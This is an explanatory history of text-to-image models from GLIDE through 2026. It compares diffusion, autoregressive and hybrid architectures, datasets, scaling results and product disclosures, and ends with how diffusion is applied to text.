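In *GLIDE* (December 2021), Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues added text input to the guided diffusion model from earlier that year. They trained a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters to encode the caption, alongside a U-Net with 2.3 billion. The transformer's output for the last token replaces the class label used in the earlier model. Its outputs for all the tokens also go to every attention layer of the U-Net, so each part of the picture can draw on particular words. A second diffusion model enlarges the result from 64×64 to 256×256.

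Nichol and colleagues tested two ways to make images match the prompt more closely. One replaced the classifier in classifier guidance with CLIP, and the other was classifier-free guidance. CLIP guidance could raise CLIP scores much further, but people preferred the classifier-free images. The difference in Elo ratings implies that those images would win about 71% of comparisons on realism and 62% on fit with the caption. The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance finds images that CLIP scores too highly.

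They then asked people to compare GLIDE with the first DALL·E. The table shows how often GLIDE won, with ties counted as half a win. DALL·E used a sampling temperature of 0.85, which makes its choices less random. This was its stronger setting in all of these comparisons.

| Conditions | More realistic | Better fit with caption |
|---|---|---|
| One sample from each | 84% | 80% |
| CLIP picks DALL·E's best sample | 87% | 69% |
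| The same, with GLIDE's images passed through DALL·E's autoencoder | 66% | 61% |

GLIDE, a diffusion model, and DALL·E, which used next-token prediction, provide one of the best-matched comparisons of the two methods. Both models came from OpenAI, were trained on the same images and used roughly the same training compute, though GLIDE had 3.5 billion parameters to DALL·E's 12 billion. GLIDE had an 87% win rate for realism, but much of that lead came from the blur introduced by DALL·E's autoencoder. When GLIDE's images were given the same blur, its win rate fell to 66%.

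GLIDE also used guidance, which DALL·E lacked. Guidance mattered more than size in a separate test, where a guided GLIDE with 300 million parameters beat an unguided version with 3.5 billion on both questions. Nobody compared an unguided GLIDE with DALL·E, so part of the remaining lead may have come from guidance rather than diffusion. Later autoregressive models also adopted guidance and improved.

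### DALL·E 2 tests both methods on the same task

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, April 2022) described DALL·E 2, which generates a picture in two stages. A network called the prior turns the caption into a CLIP image vector, and a modified GLIDE turns that vector into a picture. Two more diffusion models enlarge the picture to 1024×1024 pixels.

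The prior is useful because a caption leaves much of a picture unspecified, while an image vector also captures style and composition. In a small-scale test, a system with a prior reached an FID of 7.99, compared with 9.16 for a decoder trained directly on CLIP's text vectors (lower is better). People preferred the version with a prior 57% of the time for realism and 53% for fit with the caption. With a margin of error of about 3 points, the gain in realism is fairly clear, but the gain in following the caption is barely distinguishable from chance.

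Ramesh and colleagues built the prior in two ways. The autoregressive version compressed the image vector from 1,024 numbers to 319, rounded each to one of 1,024 levels, and predicted them in order with a transformer. The diffusion version added noise to the whole vector and trained a transformer to recover the clean one. Diffusion gave better results at a similar model size and with less training compute. This comparison is stronger evidence for diffusion than the GLIDE comparison, because the autoregressive method needed no image tokeniser that could blur the picture and both versions used guidance, but it tested the methods on short vectors rather than pictures.

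### Imagen and the frozen language model

The text encoders in GLIDE and DALL·E 2 were trained on captioned images. In May 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presented Google's Imagen, which used an encoder trained only on text. The encoder comes from T5-XXL, the largest version of Google's T5 language model, which was trained to restore corrupted passages in about 800 gigabytes of web text. It has 4.6 billion parameters, which Imagen keeps frozen. A diffusion model with 2 billion parameters generates a 64×64 image from the encoded prompt, and two smaller diffusion models enlarge it to 1024×1024.

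Saharia and colleagues varied the sizes of the text encoder and the U-Net. Enlarging either one helped, but enlarging the encoder improved realism and fit with the prompt much more. The comparison somewhat favours the encoder because its sizes spanned a wider range. The T5 family runs from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, while Imagen's base image networks had between 300 million and 2 billion. Still, a larger encoder added relatively little computation, because its weights were frozen and the team could encode every caption once in advance, whereas a larger U-Net needs more computation at every training and sampling step.

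T5-XXL and CLIP's text encoder did equally well on COCO captions, which describe ordinary scenes. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts such as "A horse riding an astronaut", raters preferred how well images made with T5-XXL matched the prompt in all 11 categories. Saharia and colleagues concluded that language models encode complex prompts better than encoders trained on captioned images. But CLIP's text encoder was far smaller, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from the type of training and how much from size.

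Imagen's results also depended on a fix unrelated to language. Strong guidance pushes pixel estimates beyond the valid range of −1 to 1, and clipping them to that range leaves garish colours. At each step, Imagen finds a high percentile $s$ of the absolute pixel values, clips the estimates to $\pm s$, and divides them by $s$. If $s$ is 1.6, a pixel at 1.6 becomes 1 and a pixel at 0.8 becomes 0.5, which preserves the contrast between them. This let Imagen use much stronger guidance than earlier systems.

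On COCO, Imagen had an FID of 7.27, compared with 10.39 for DALL·E 2 and 12.24 for GLIDE. When raters were asked whether an Imagen picture or a real photograph looked more realistic, they chose the Imagen picture 39.5% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. When prompts about people were excluded, they chose the Imagen picture 43.9% of the time.

Later evidence suggests that a finished system can work with a much smaller encoder. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025) trained smaller T5 encoders to replace T5-XXL in FLUX, a 12-billion-parameter image model that also uses it. With an encoder 50 times smaller, FID rose only from 22.36 to 24.32, but the score for assigning the right colours to objects fell from 79 to 73, and the share of images with a requested phrase spelled correctly fell from 51% to 36%. These figures may overstate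 how well the small encoders perform, because they were trained on prompts similar to those in the tests. They also learned by imitating T5-XXL, so the study does not show that a large encoder was unnecessary for training Imagen.

### Parti, the autoregressive rival

In June 2022, a month after Imagen, another Google team published a next-token model that matched it. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu et al., 2022) treats image generation as translation, with the prompt as the source sentence and 1,024 image tokens as the target. The model, Parti, resembles the first DALL·E but has a better image tokeniser, classifier-free guidance and more parameters. The team trained four sizes of it on the same data.

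| Parameters | FID on COCO |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

The largest Parti model's FID is 0.04 below Imagen's, which is a tie, but the conditions differed. Parti generated 16 images for each prompt and kept the one that a separate network scored as the best match, while Imagen generated one. Parti also had 20 billion parameters, compared with 7.6 billion for Imagen, including its text encoder. Neither paper reports a human comparison of the two models.

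FID on COCO is also a weak test of how well a system follows its prompt. Yu and colleagues scored 30,000 random photographs from COCO's training set, unrelated to the captions, and got 2.47, far better than Imagen or Parti. Enlarging Parti from 3 billion to 20 billion parameters lowered its FID by less than a point, but on 1,600 more varied prompts, people judged that the larger model matched the text better in 63% of comparisons. Prompts that asked for writing in the picture were among those with the largest gains.

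The tie still shows that diffusion was not necessary for good text-to-image results in 2022. With enough scale, guidance and a better tokeniser, next-token prediction improved from an FID of about 28 for the first DALL·E to 7.23 in 17 months. Diffusion reached a similar score with a smaller model and without selecting the best of several candidate images, so its advantage was more in efficiency than in peak quality.

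Parti's results on text encoders seem to conflict with Imagen's, but both can be right because the encoders differed in training and size. Pretraining the encoder on text and on image-caption pairs helped the 3-billion-parameter Parti only marginally. But Yu and colleagues kept training it together with the image generator, and its general language ability deteriorated. Imagen's encoder was frozen, which prevented this deterioration, and it was also much larger than the encoder in the 3-billion-parameter Parti.

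### Open data and an open model

OpenAI trained CLIP and DALL·E on hundreds of millions of captioned images that it did not share. The volunteer group LAION built a public substitute, releasing 400 million image-caption pairs in 2021 (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, *LAION-400M*) and later 5.85 billion. Imagen and Parti both used the smaller collection as part of their training data.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built the larger dataset, *LAION-5B*, from Common Crawl, the web archive that had also supplied text for T5 and GPT-3. They looked for images with alt text, the description a web page provides for screen readers. About 300 small cloud machines downloaded the images, and CLIP then measured the similarity between each image and its text. For English, the team discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.28. This removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates. The remaining 2.3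 billion English pairs formed a collection more than 20 times larger than any English one other groups had released.

By then, researchers used CLIP to filter training data, encode prompts in many systems and score the results. A weakness in CLIP, such as its poor ability to count, could therefore affect a model without lowering its CLIP score.

Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B only for academic research, because filtering at this scale lets harmful images through. LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

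Stable Diffusion, the best-known model trained on the data, came out on 22 August 2022. It is a latent diffusion model from Rombach's group, Runway and Stability AI, with a U-Net of 860 million parameters and a text encoder from CLIP. Anyone could download the weights and run them on a gaming computer. Google had kept Imagen private, citing the risk of misuse and the biases in its training data.

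August 2022 is a reasonable date for the start of wide use, though products arrived over several months. Midjourney opened its image generator to the public in July. OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL·E 2 in September, when it reported 1.5 million users making 2 million images a day. Wide use therefore began seven years after the first diffusion paper, two years after the first competitive result and 15 months after diffusion overtook GANs on ImageNet.

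Open weights also let users apply LoRA, a method that Microsoft researchers had designed in 2021 for adapting language models. LoRA freezes the original network and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices, to each chosen weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million. Hobbyists could use LoRA to teach Stable Diffusion a new character or drawing style and share the result as a small file.

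### Machine-written captions

Alt text often describes an image poorly. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues give the example of a picture of a bathtub whose alt text is a garbled advertisement for a plumbing shop. Even accurate captions tend to leave out the background and the colours, positions and number of objects. In October 2023 OpenAI introduced DALL·E 3, which was trained mostly on captions generated by another model.

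The captioner is a language model that also takes a CLIP vector of the image as input. Betker and colleagues trained it on ordinary web captions, then fine-tuned one version to describe the main subject briefly and another to describe everything in detail. To measure the effect, they trained three identical diffusion models for 500,000 steps on the same images. One used the original captions, another 95% short synthetic captions, and the third 95% detailed synthetic captions.

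Both models trained with synthetic captions had slightly higher CLIP scores than the baseline when scored against the original captions, and markedly higher scores against detailed captions. The larger gain is partly to be expected, since a model should do better on the style of text it was trained on. The small gain on original captions is more informative, because that test favoured the baseline. In a separate test, scores rose as the share of synthetic captions increased from 80% to 90% to 95%. An early version with 65% did so badly that the team dropped it.

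A model trained on long descriptions works best with long prompts, but few users write them, so GPT-4 first expands the user's request. According to a version of GPT-4 that can judge images, DALL·E 3 followed 70.4% of the original DrawBench prompts and 81.0% of the expanded ones. Expansion helped DALL·E 2 much less, raising its score from 49.0% to 52.4%. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL·E 3 had many other improvements, so only the experiment with three identical models isolates the effect of the captions.

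### The Diffusion Transformer

GLIDE, DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all generated images with a U-Net. In December 2022, William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer. Their Diffusion Transformer (DiT) works on latent diffusion's compressed images, which here are 32×32 grids with four numbers at each position. It cuts each grid into square patches and turns each patch into a token. Patches of 2×2 positions give 256 tokens, each made from 16 numbers.

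The rest of the design closely follows a language model, except that no mask hides later tokens. A linear layer turns each patch into a longer vector, and position codes record where the patch came from. The noise level and class label set the scale and offset of values inside each block. A final linear layer turns each token into a noise estimate for its patch.

Halving the patch width quadruples the number of tokens and roughly quadruples the computation, but barely changes the number of parameters. Peebles and Xie could therefore vary parameters and computation separately. The table lists some of their networks after 400,000 training steps on ImageNet, without guidance. Gigaflops are billions of operations, counted here for one run of the network.

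| Parameters | Patch width | Tokens | Gigaflops | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 2 | 256 | 6.1 | 68.4 |
| 130 million | 4 | 64 | 5.6 | 68.4 |
| 675 million | 8 | 16 | 7.4 | 106.4 |
| 675 million | 4 | 64 | 29.1 | 43.0 |
| 675 million | 2 | 256 | 118.6 | 19.5 |

One of the first two networks has four times as many parameters as the other, but they use similar computation and have the same FID. Across all 12 networks, computation and FID had a correlation of −0.93, though the network with the coarsest patches did much worse than expected for its computation. Extra sampling steps could not make up for a smaller network. The largest model with 128 steps beat the next largest with 1,000 steps, while using a fifth of the computation per image.

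After 7 million steps and with guidance, the largest DiT reached an FID of 2.27, against 3.60 for the best latent diffusion model with a U-Net. The systems also differed in their autoencoders and length of training, so the comparison does not prove that transformers are inherently better. There is stronger evidence that diffusion can work without a U-Net and that a standard transformer improves predictably with more computation. Replacing the U-Net with a transformer also let image researchers reuse the software and hardware methods that language laboratories had developed for training large models.

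### Rectified flow and Stable Diffusion 3

Another change came from the mathematics of moving one probability distribution onto another, not from language models. In September 2022 Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu proposed rectified flow, and other groups published closely related methods under names such as flow matching. Shirvani describes these methods as learning a velocity field that carries random noise to realistic data, usually in fewer steps.

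Rectified flow connects each training image $x_0$ to a noise sample $\epsilon$ by a straight line:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

The velocity along the line is $\epsilon-x_0$, and the network learns to predict it from $x_t$ and $t$ by minimising

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

To generate an image, the program starts from noise at $t=1$ and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity until it reaches $t=0$. For example, the light pixel with value 0.8 and noise of −0.5 is at 0.15 halfway along the line, and its velocity is −1.3. Subtracting half of that velocity takes it to 0.8 in a single step.

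In practice, sampling takes more steps because many lines pass near the same point, and the network can only predict their average velocity. The sampling paths are therefore curved, even though the training lines are straight. Liu and colleagues proposed straightening the paths by generating images from known noise and retraining the network on the resulting noise-image pairs. The method is still closely related to ordinary diffusion, because the noise can be recovered from the velocity as $\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)\,v$.

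In March 2024 Patrick Esser and colleagues at Stability AI combined rectified flow with a transformer in Stable Diffusion 3. Tselepi and colleagues use it as their main example of a diffusion transformer. Esser's team compared 61 variants of the training method. Plain rectified flow did well with few sampling steps but lost its advantage with more. The best variant trained more often on middle values of the timestep $t$, where the velocity is hardest to predict. Prediction is easier near $t=1$, because the input is almost pure noise and the best guess is close to that noise minus the average image.

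The transformer in Stable Diffusion 3 uses separate weights for words and image patches, since their vectors have little in common, but applies attention to both together. The representation of a word can therefore change as the image forms, whereas in Imagen the encoded prompt stays fixed. Pretrained encoders, two from the CLIP family and T5-XXL, still provide the initial representation of the prompt.

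The network can run without T5, so Esser and colleagues asked people to compare images made with and without it. Images made without T5 won 50% of comparisons on visual quality, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on spelling. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a large text encoder matters most for writing inside pictures. Esser and colleagues also used synthetic captions for half of the training examples, and the score on a test of objects, colours and positions rose from 43% to 50%. This supports OpenAI's caption result with a measure other than the CLIP score.

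### Scaling laws for diffusion

Esser and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that the loss on new images fell smoothly as model size and training time increased, with no sign of levelling off. Lower loss also went with better ratings from people. This link matters for forecasting because in 2020 a better likelihood had often failed to produce better pictures.

In October 2024 Zhengyang Liang and colleagues fitted explicit scaling laws to diffusion transformers for text-to-image generation. They trained models with compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $6\times10^{18}$ operations and found the model size with the lowest loss for each budget. The best number of parameters grew roughly as $C^{0.57}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.43}$, where $C$ is compute. With ten times more compute, the best model is therefore about 3.7 times larger and trains on about 2.7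 times more data. This is similar to the Chinchilla rule for language models, which increases model size and data almost equally, but it favours larger models slightly more.

The fit predicted the loss of a billion-parameter model trained with $10^{21}$ operations, about 170 times the largest budget used to make the fit. This is a useful test, but GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute. The work came almost five years after the first scaling laws for language models and two years after image generators had become popular products, so diffusion reached wide use without such laws.

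### Which parts moved

None of the components that moved from language models to diffusion depends on what the image network predicts. A frozen T5 encoder can work with a model that predicts either noise or velocity, and a transformer can process patches in any order. Filtering web pages and adapting a frozen network with LoRA don't depend on the training objective either. Researchers could therefore add these parts one at a time to a diffusion system that already worked.

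Next-token prediction was an alternative to diffusion for generating images. It performed worse than diffusion in GLIDE's comparison and in the test of DALL·E 2's prior, and Parti needed far more parameters to match diffusion models. Diffusion systems instead used next-token prediction to write text. In DALL·E 3, a captioner writes the training descriptions and GPT-4 rewrites the prompts.

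## 2021 to 2026: next-token image models return and diffusion reaches text

By mid-2022 next-token models could match diffusion models' scores on images, but only with a much larger network. They were still slow, and encoding images with a codebook lost detail. Researchers found ways around both problems in 2024, and in March 2025 a next-token model became the default image generator in ChatGPT. Meanwhile, diffusion spread from images to language, and by 2025 a start-up was selling a diffusion model that writes text and code.

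### Predicting an image scale by scale

Earlier next-token models processed images row by row, an order that suits text better than pictures. A model trained this way can't fill in the top of an image from the bottom. Row-by-row order also doesn't suit the tokens, because the tokeniser's encoder lets every patch influence every other, so the first token already carries information about the last.

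Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, went from coarse to fine instead. Their model, VAR, first predicts a single token for the whole image, then a 2×2 map of tokens, and continues through larger maps up to 16×16. If $r_k$ is the $k$-th map, the chain rule becomes

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(r_k\mid r_1,\dots,r_{k-1}).$$

The model generates all the tokens in a map at once, so a 256×256 image takes 10 runs of the network instead of 256.

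This needs a new tokeniser, in which each map stores only what the coarser maps missed. The encoder produces a grid of features. The program shrinks the grid to one cell, replaces that cell with the nearest codebook entry, enlarges it to full size and subtracts it from the grid. It then shrinks the remainder to 2×2 and repeats the process. For example, if the grid's four cells held 5, 5, 9 and 9, the first map would store their average, 7, and the second would store −2, −2, 2 and 2, ignoring rounding to the codebook. To rebuild the image, the program adds up the enlarged maps and decodes the sum.

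The table gives results on ImageNet at 256×256, with lower FID better.

| Model | Method | Parameters | Network runs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | Next token | 1.4 billion | 256 | 15.78 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 675 million | 250 | 2.27 |
| L-DiT-3B | Diffusion | 3 billion | 250 | 2.10 |
| VAR | Next scale | 600 million | 10 | 2.57 |
| VAR | Next scale | 1 billion | 10 | 2.09 |
| VAR | Next scale | 2 billion | 10 | 1.92 |

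At around 600 million parameters, the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2 is still slightly better than VAR. VAR's clearer advantages are speed and steady improvement with size. DiT-XL/2 takes 45 times as long per image as the largest VAR. With rejection sampling, which discards weaker samples, VAR's FID falls to 1.73, slightly below the 1.78 of real photographs from the validation set.

Most of the improvement came from the new prediction order. In a test with networks of about 200 million parameters, switching from next-token to next-scale prediction lowered FID from 18.65 to 5.22. Classifier-free guidance later lowered FID from 4.64 to 3.60.

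Tian and colleagues state that total computation grows as $n^6$ for the row-by-row method and $n^4$ for VAR, where $n$ is the width of the token grid. The $n^6$ figure applies only if the program recomputes attention among all earlier tokens at every step. Language models normally store those results, which reduces row-by-row generation to $n^4$ as well. VAR's practical advantage therefore comes mainly from having fewer steps that must run in sequence.

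They also trained 12 models, from 18 million to 2 billion parameters, and the test loss closely followed a power law, with a correlation of −0.998. For the finest map the exponent was −0.23, so a model ten times larger has a loss about 41% lower. The same increase in size reduced the share of wrongly predicted tokens by less than 4%. Many different tokens are plausible at any position in the finest map, so the loss can fall a good deal while the model predicts the exact token only slightly more often.

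VAR handled only ImageNet classes. In December 2024 ByteDance researchers extended next-scale prediction to written prompts with a model called Infinity.

### Diffusion inside an autoregressive model

A standard next-token model needs a codebook because it outputs a probability for every item on a finite list. In June 2024 Tianhong Li, Kaiming He and colleagues removed that requirement in *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization*. Each token in their model, MAR, is a short list of continuous numbers. For each position, a large transformer outputs a vector $z$ that summarises the information the other tokens provide about it. A much smaller network, trained with the usual noise-prediction loss, then generates the token by diffusion, conditioned on $z$. The small network runs many times per token, but this takes little compute compared with running the transformer.

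MAR also fills in tokens in a random order, several at a time, and lets each position use all the known tokens. With this arrangement, replacing the codebook with the diffusion loss lowered FID from 3.69 to 1.98. In a row-by-row model, the same change lowered it only from 4.92 to 4.69. The largest MAR, with 943 million parameters, reached an FID of 1.55.

Transfusion, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta and other institutions published in August 2024, combines the methods differently. One transformer learns to predict the next token in text and the noise in images, with the loss

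$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{diffusion}},\qquad \lambda=5.$$

Each word can draw only on what came before it, as in a standard language model, while the patches of an image can all draw on each other. The model writes text until it produces a marker for the start of an image. The program then adds a block of noise to the sequence and runs the denoising steps, after which the model returns to writing text.

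Zhou and colleagues compared Transfusion with Chameleon, an earlier Meta design that turned images into codebook tokens and predicted everything as one sequence. Transfusion reached the same FID with about one thirty-fourth of the training compute. It also reached the same loss on text with 50% to 60% of the compute. Both designs treat text identically, which suggests that predicting image codes took up capacity in Chameleon. The comparison doesn't separate the benefits of diffusion from those of dropping the codebook, because Transfusion changed both. A Transfusion model with 7 billion parameters was competitive with dedicated image generators such as DALL·E 2 and SDXL.

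### What developers have disclosed about their products

xAI added an autoregressive image model, Aurora, to its Grok chatbot in December 2024. Autoregressive image generation drew far more attention on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with image generation built into its language model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) calls the new system "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT" and contrasts it with DALL·E, a diffusion model. OpenAI had used the autoregressive method before, in the first version of DALL·E.

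Users could now refine a picture through conversation, upload images as examples, and ask for long passages of text in the image. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) says the model can handle 10 to 20 different objects in a prompt, while other systems struggle with five to eight. Many of the pictures on that page are the best of about eight attempts, and generating a picture could take up to a minute. The Verge reported that the system generates images from left to right and top to bottom. Gabriel Goh, who led the work at OpenAI, speculated to The Verge that this order explains why the system is better at spelling and at giving each object the right properties. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the cause, and GPT-4o also differed from DALL·E 3 in its training data, size and access to the conversation.

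The system card doesn't explain how the model's output becomes pixels. The launch post contains a hint in a sample picture of a whiteboard, which shows the diagram "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". The board also has a proposal to combine an autoregressive model with a powerful decoder. But someone asked the model to draw this text, and OpenAI did not present it as a specification.

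Commentators have drawn the same conclusion from it and from the product's behaviour. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, said the best guess was that GPT-4o generates a rough image autoregressively, which a diffusion model then uses as its starting point instead of random noise. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) trained a classifier to tell images decoded by diffusion from images made by a VAR-like model. The classifier placed GPT-4o's images in the diffusion group. This is better evidence than guesswork, but the classifier had only two options, so it would have assigned the images to one of them even if OpenAI had used a third design.

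Google has disclosed less about how its image models work. Nano Banana came out in August 2025 and Nano Banana Pro on 20 November. Fortin and Raisinghani's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model* identifies the first as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and says the second is built on the language model Gemini 3 Pro. Under "architecture", Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* only repeats that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a transformer that accepts text, images and audio as input, which does not establish how it produces an image. Calling the Nano Banana models autoregressive is therefore an inference from their close connection with a language model.

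Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, according to Google figures reported in Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025). Google released its image model Nano Banana during that period, but how much it contributed to the growth is unknown.

OpenAI disclosed less about how its image models work as they improved. GPT Image 2, released in April 2026, has a thinking mode that can search the web and plan before generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes this mode but not the image generator. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, the company declined to say whether the model uses diffusion, autoregression or both.

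Outsiders have described the undisclosed architecture confidently, but their accounts don't always agree. Trilogy AI's *How the Machines Finally Learned to Draw* describes a transformer that predicts visual tokens, followed by a small diffusion decoder. It calls this the Transfusion architecture, but in Transfusion the main transformer removes the noise itself. Toback's *A New Top Banana* attributes the planning to OpenAI's GPT-5 series, while The Next Web attributes it to the older o-series. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), for the successor model, covers training data and safety tests but again omits the architecture.

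That card does show how much better image models have become at writing text inside pictures. OpenAI tested the model's knowledge of biology and hacking by adapting exams made for language models and having the image model draw its reasoning and final answer as legible text.

Planning helps some images much more than others. In preference tests reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card*, thinking and web search raised the overall score of the model, also called Nano Banana 2, from 1,073 to 1,079, which is within the margin of error. Its score for the factual accuracy of infographics rose from 1,074 to 1,114.

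### Which image models lead, and what makes their pixels

For public rankings, people choose between two pictures made from the same prompt, and their choices are converted into ratings like those used in chess. The ratings in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which includes models released up to September 2026. The methods listed are as described by the developers.

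| Model | Released | Disclosed method | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | None | 1,195 |
| Nano Banana 2 | February 2026 | None | 1,124 |
| Seedream 4.0 | September 2025 | Diffusion | 1,028 |
| GPT Image 1 (from GPT-4o) | April 2025 | Autoregressive, decoder unknown | 1,010 |
| FLUX.2 [dev], open | November 2025 | Rectified flow | 1,000 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct, open | January 2026 | Language model with diffusion | 994 |
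| Imagen 3 (v002) | December 2024 | Diffusion | 915 |
| GLM-Image, open | January 2026 | Next token, then diffusion | 889 |
| Infinity 8B, open | February 2025 | Next scale | 874 |
| Janus Pro, open | January 2025 | Next token | 532 |

GPT Image 1 is rated 95 points above Imagen 3, the highest-rated earlier model on the list. That gap implies that people would prefer GPT Image 1's pictures to Imagen 3's about 63% of the time, so spring 2025 is a reasonable date for when an autoregressive product overtook diffusion. By September, ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, a diffusion transformer, was slightly ahead of GPT Image 1.

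OpenAI led at the end of November 2026. In the art category of Arena (2026), another ranking based on votes, its models held the top three places, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 was fourth and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 was thirteenth. The size of any lead depends heavily on the voters and the prompts. The Next Web reported that GPT Image 2 entered Arena 242 points ahead of Nano Banana 2, which implies that it wins 80% of comparisons between the two. On the list from Artificial Analysis, the same two models are 47 points apart, which implies a win rate of about 57%.

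The methods are easier to compare in open models. Janus Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, predicts codebook tokens as earlier image models did and is rated below DALL·E 2. Infinity, which uses next-scale prediction, is rated much higher, ahead of the diffusion models FLUX.1 [dev] (841) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (839). Newer diffusion models have passed it.

The open hybrids still use diffusion to produce the picture. In GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a 9-billion-parameter language model writes image tokens that set the layout and content, and a 7-billion-parameter diffusion transformer turns them into a detailed image. Its rating is close to the 888 of Alibaba's first Qwen-Image, a diffusion model released five months earlier. *HunyuanImage 3.0 uses reinforcement learning and thinking tokens to better understand prompts* describes Tencent's model as a diffusion transformer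 with 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any token. Tencent built it from a language model and trained it much like Transfusion, with next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images.

Diffusion therefore still dominates among open image models with a published design. The same can't be verified for the leading products, which are built into language models or closely connected to them. On 12 May 2026, OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, its last image products publicly known to be diffusion models. Diffusion may well still produce the leading products' final pixels, as the evidence on GPT-4o suggests, but neither OpenAI nor Google has confirmed this.

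Diffusion has a stronger position in video than in still images. OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo 3 and the open models Wan 2.1 and HunyuanVideo are all diffusion systems, according to their developers. A few seconds of video contain many times more tokens than a picture, and Tian and colleagues consider ordinary next-token prediction impractical at high resolution because it requires too much computation. Some newer systems are autoregressive over units larger than a token. MAGI-1, from Sand AI, generates video in chunks of 24 frames, using diffusion to produce each chunk conditioned on the earlier ones.

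### How to add noise to words

The 2015 diffusion paper included a version for strings of zeros and ones. Applying the same idea to text means handling a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, with no obvious way to change a word slightly. One option, used by Stanford's Diffusion-LM in 2022, is to convert words to vectors and add Gaussian noise to the vectors, but the output must then be rounded back to words.

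Jacob Austin, Daniel Johnson, Jonathan Ho and colleagues at Google kept the tokens discrete in a 2021 method called D3PM. Noise is defined by a table $Q_t$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that token $i$ turns into token $j$ at step $t$. If a token is written as a row vector $x$ with a single 1 at its position in the vocabulary, then

$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathrm{Cat}\big(x_t;\,x_{t-1}Q_t\big),\qquad q(x_t\mid x_0)=\mathrm{Cat}\big(x_t;\,x_0\,Q_1Q_2\cdots Q_t\big),$$

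where $\mathrm{Cat}$ means drawing one token from the listed probabilities. The second formula lets the program jump to any noise level in one calculation, as in image diffusion.

The table can replace a token with a random one or with a special mask symbol that never changes back. For images, it can also make changes to nearby shades more likely than changes to distant ones. On CIFAR-10, the nearby-shade version reached an FID of 7.34, while masking scored about 31 (lower is better). Text tokens have no comparable ordering, and masking worked best for text.

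Later work simplified masked diffusion considerably. Pick a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, hide each token with probability $t$, and train a transformer to predict the hidden ones:

$$L=-\,\mathbb E_{t,x_t}\Big[\frac1t\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta\big(x_0^i\mid x_t\big)\Big].$$

At a rate of 0.1, only about a tenth of the tokens contribute, and the factor $1/t$ multiplies their loss by 10, so light and heavy masking count equally. The weighted loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Google used a similar exercise in 2018 to train BERT, a network for understanding text, but masked only about 15% of the tokens. Training on every rate up to 100% lets a model generate a whole passage from scratch, starting with a row of masks. At each step the network predicts all the missing tokens, and the program keeps some of them, often the most probable.

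Diffusion is harder to apply to text than to images. Changing a pixel's shade from 51 to 52 leaves a picture nearly the same, so a diffusion model can move gradually towards an image, but there are no intermediate steps between two words. Score matching also can't be used in its usual form, because a probability defined on separate tokens has no slope. Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford replaced the slope with probability ratios, $p(y)/p(x)$, for sequences $x$ and $y$ that differ in one token.

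Filling in several words at once can also produce combinations that don't belong together. Suppose a sentence ends with two masks and the right answer is either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The network correctly gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the first mask, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. If the program draws the two words independently, half the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling one mask per step avoids this but is slower. Gaussian diffusion changes an image in small steps, so the pixels can adjust to each other throughout.

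Text also has much less detail that a model can ignore. Diffusion overtook its rivals on images after Ho and colleagues stopped weighting training towards barely visible noise. That option hardly exists for a computer program, where one wrong symbol can break everything. Diffusion also faced stronger competition on text, because autoregressive models already made very good use of the natural order of words.

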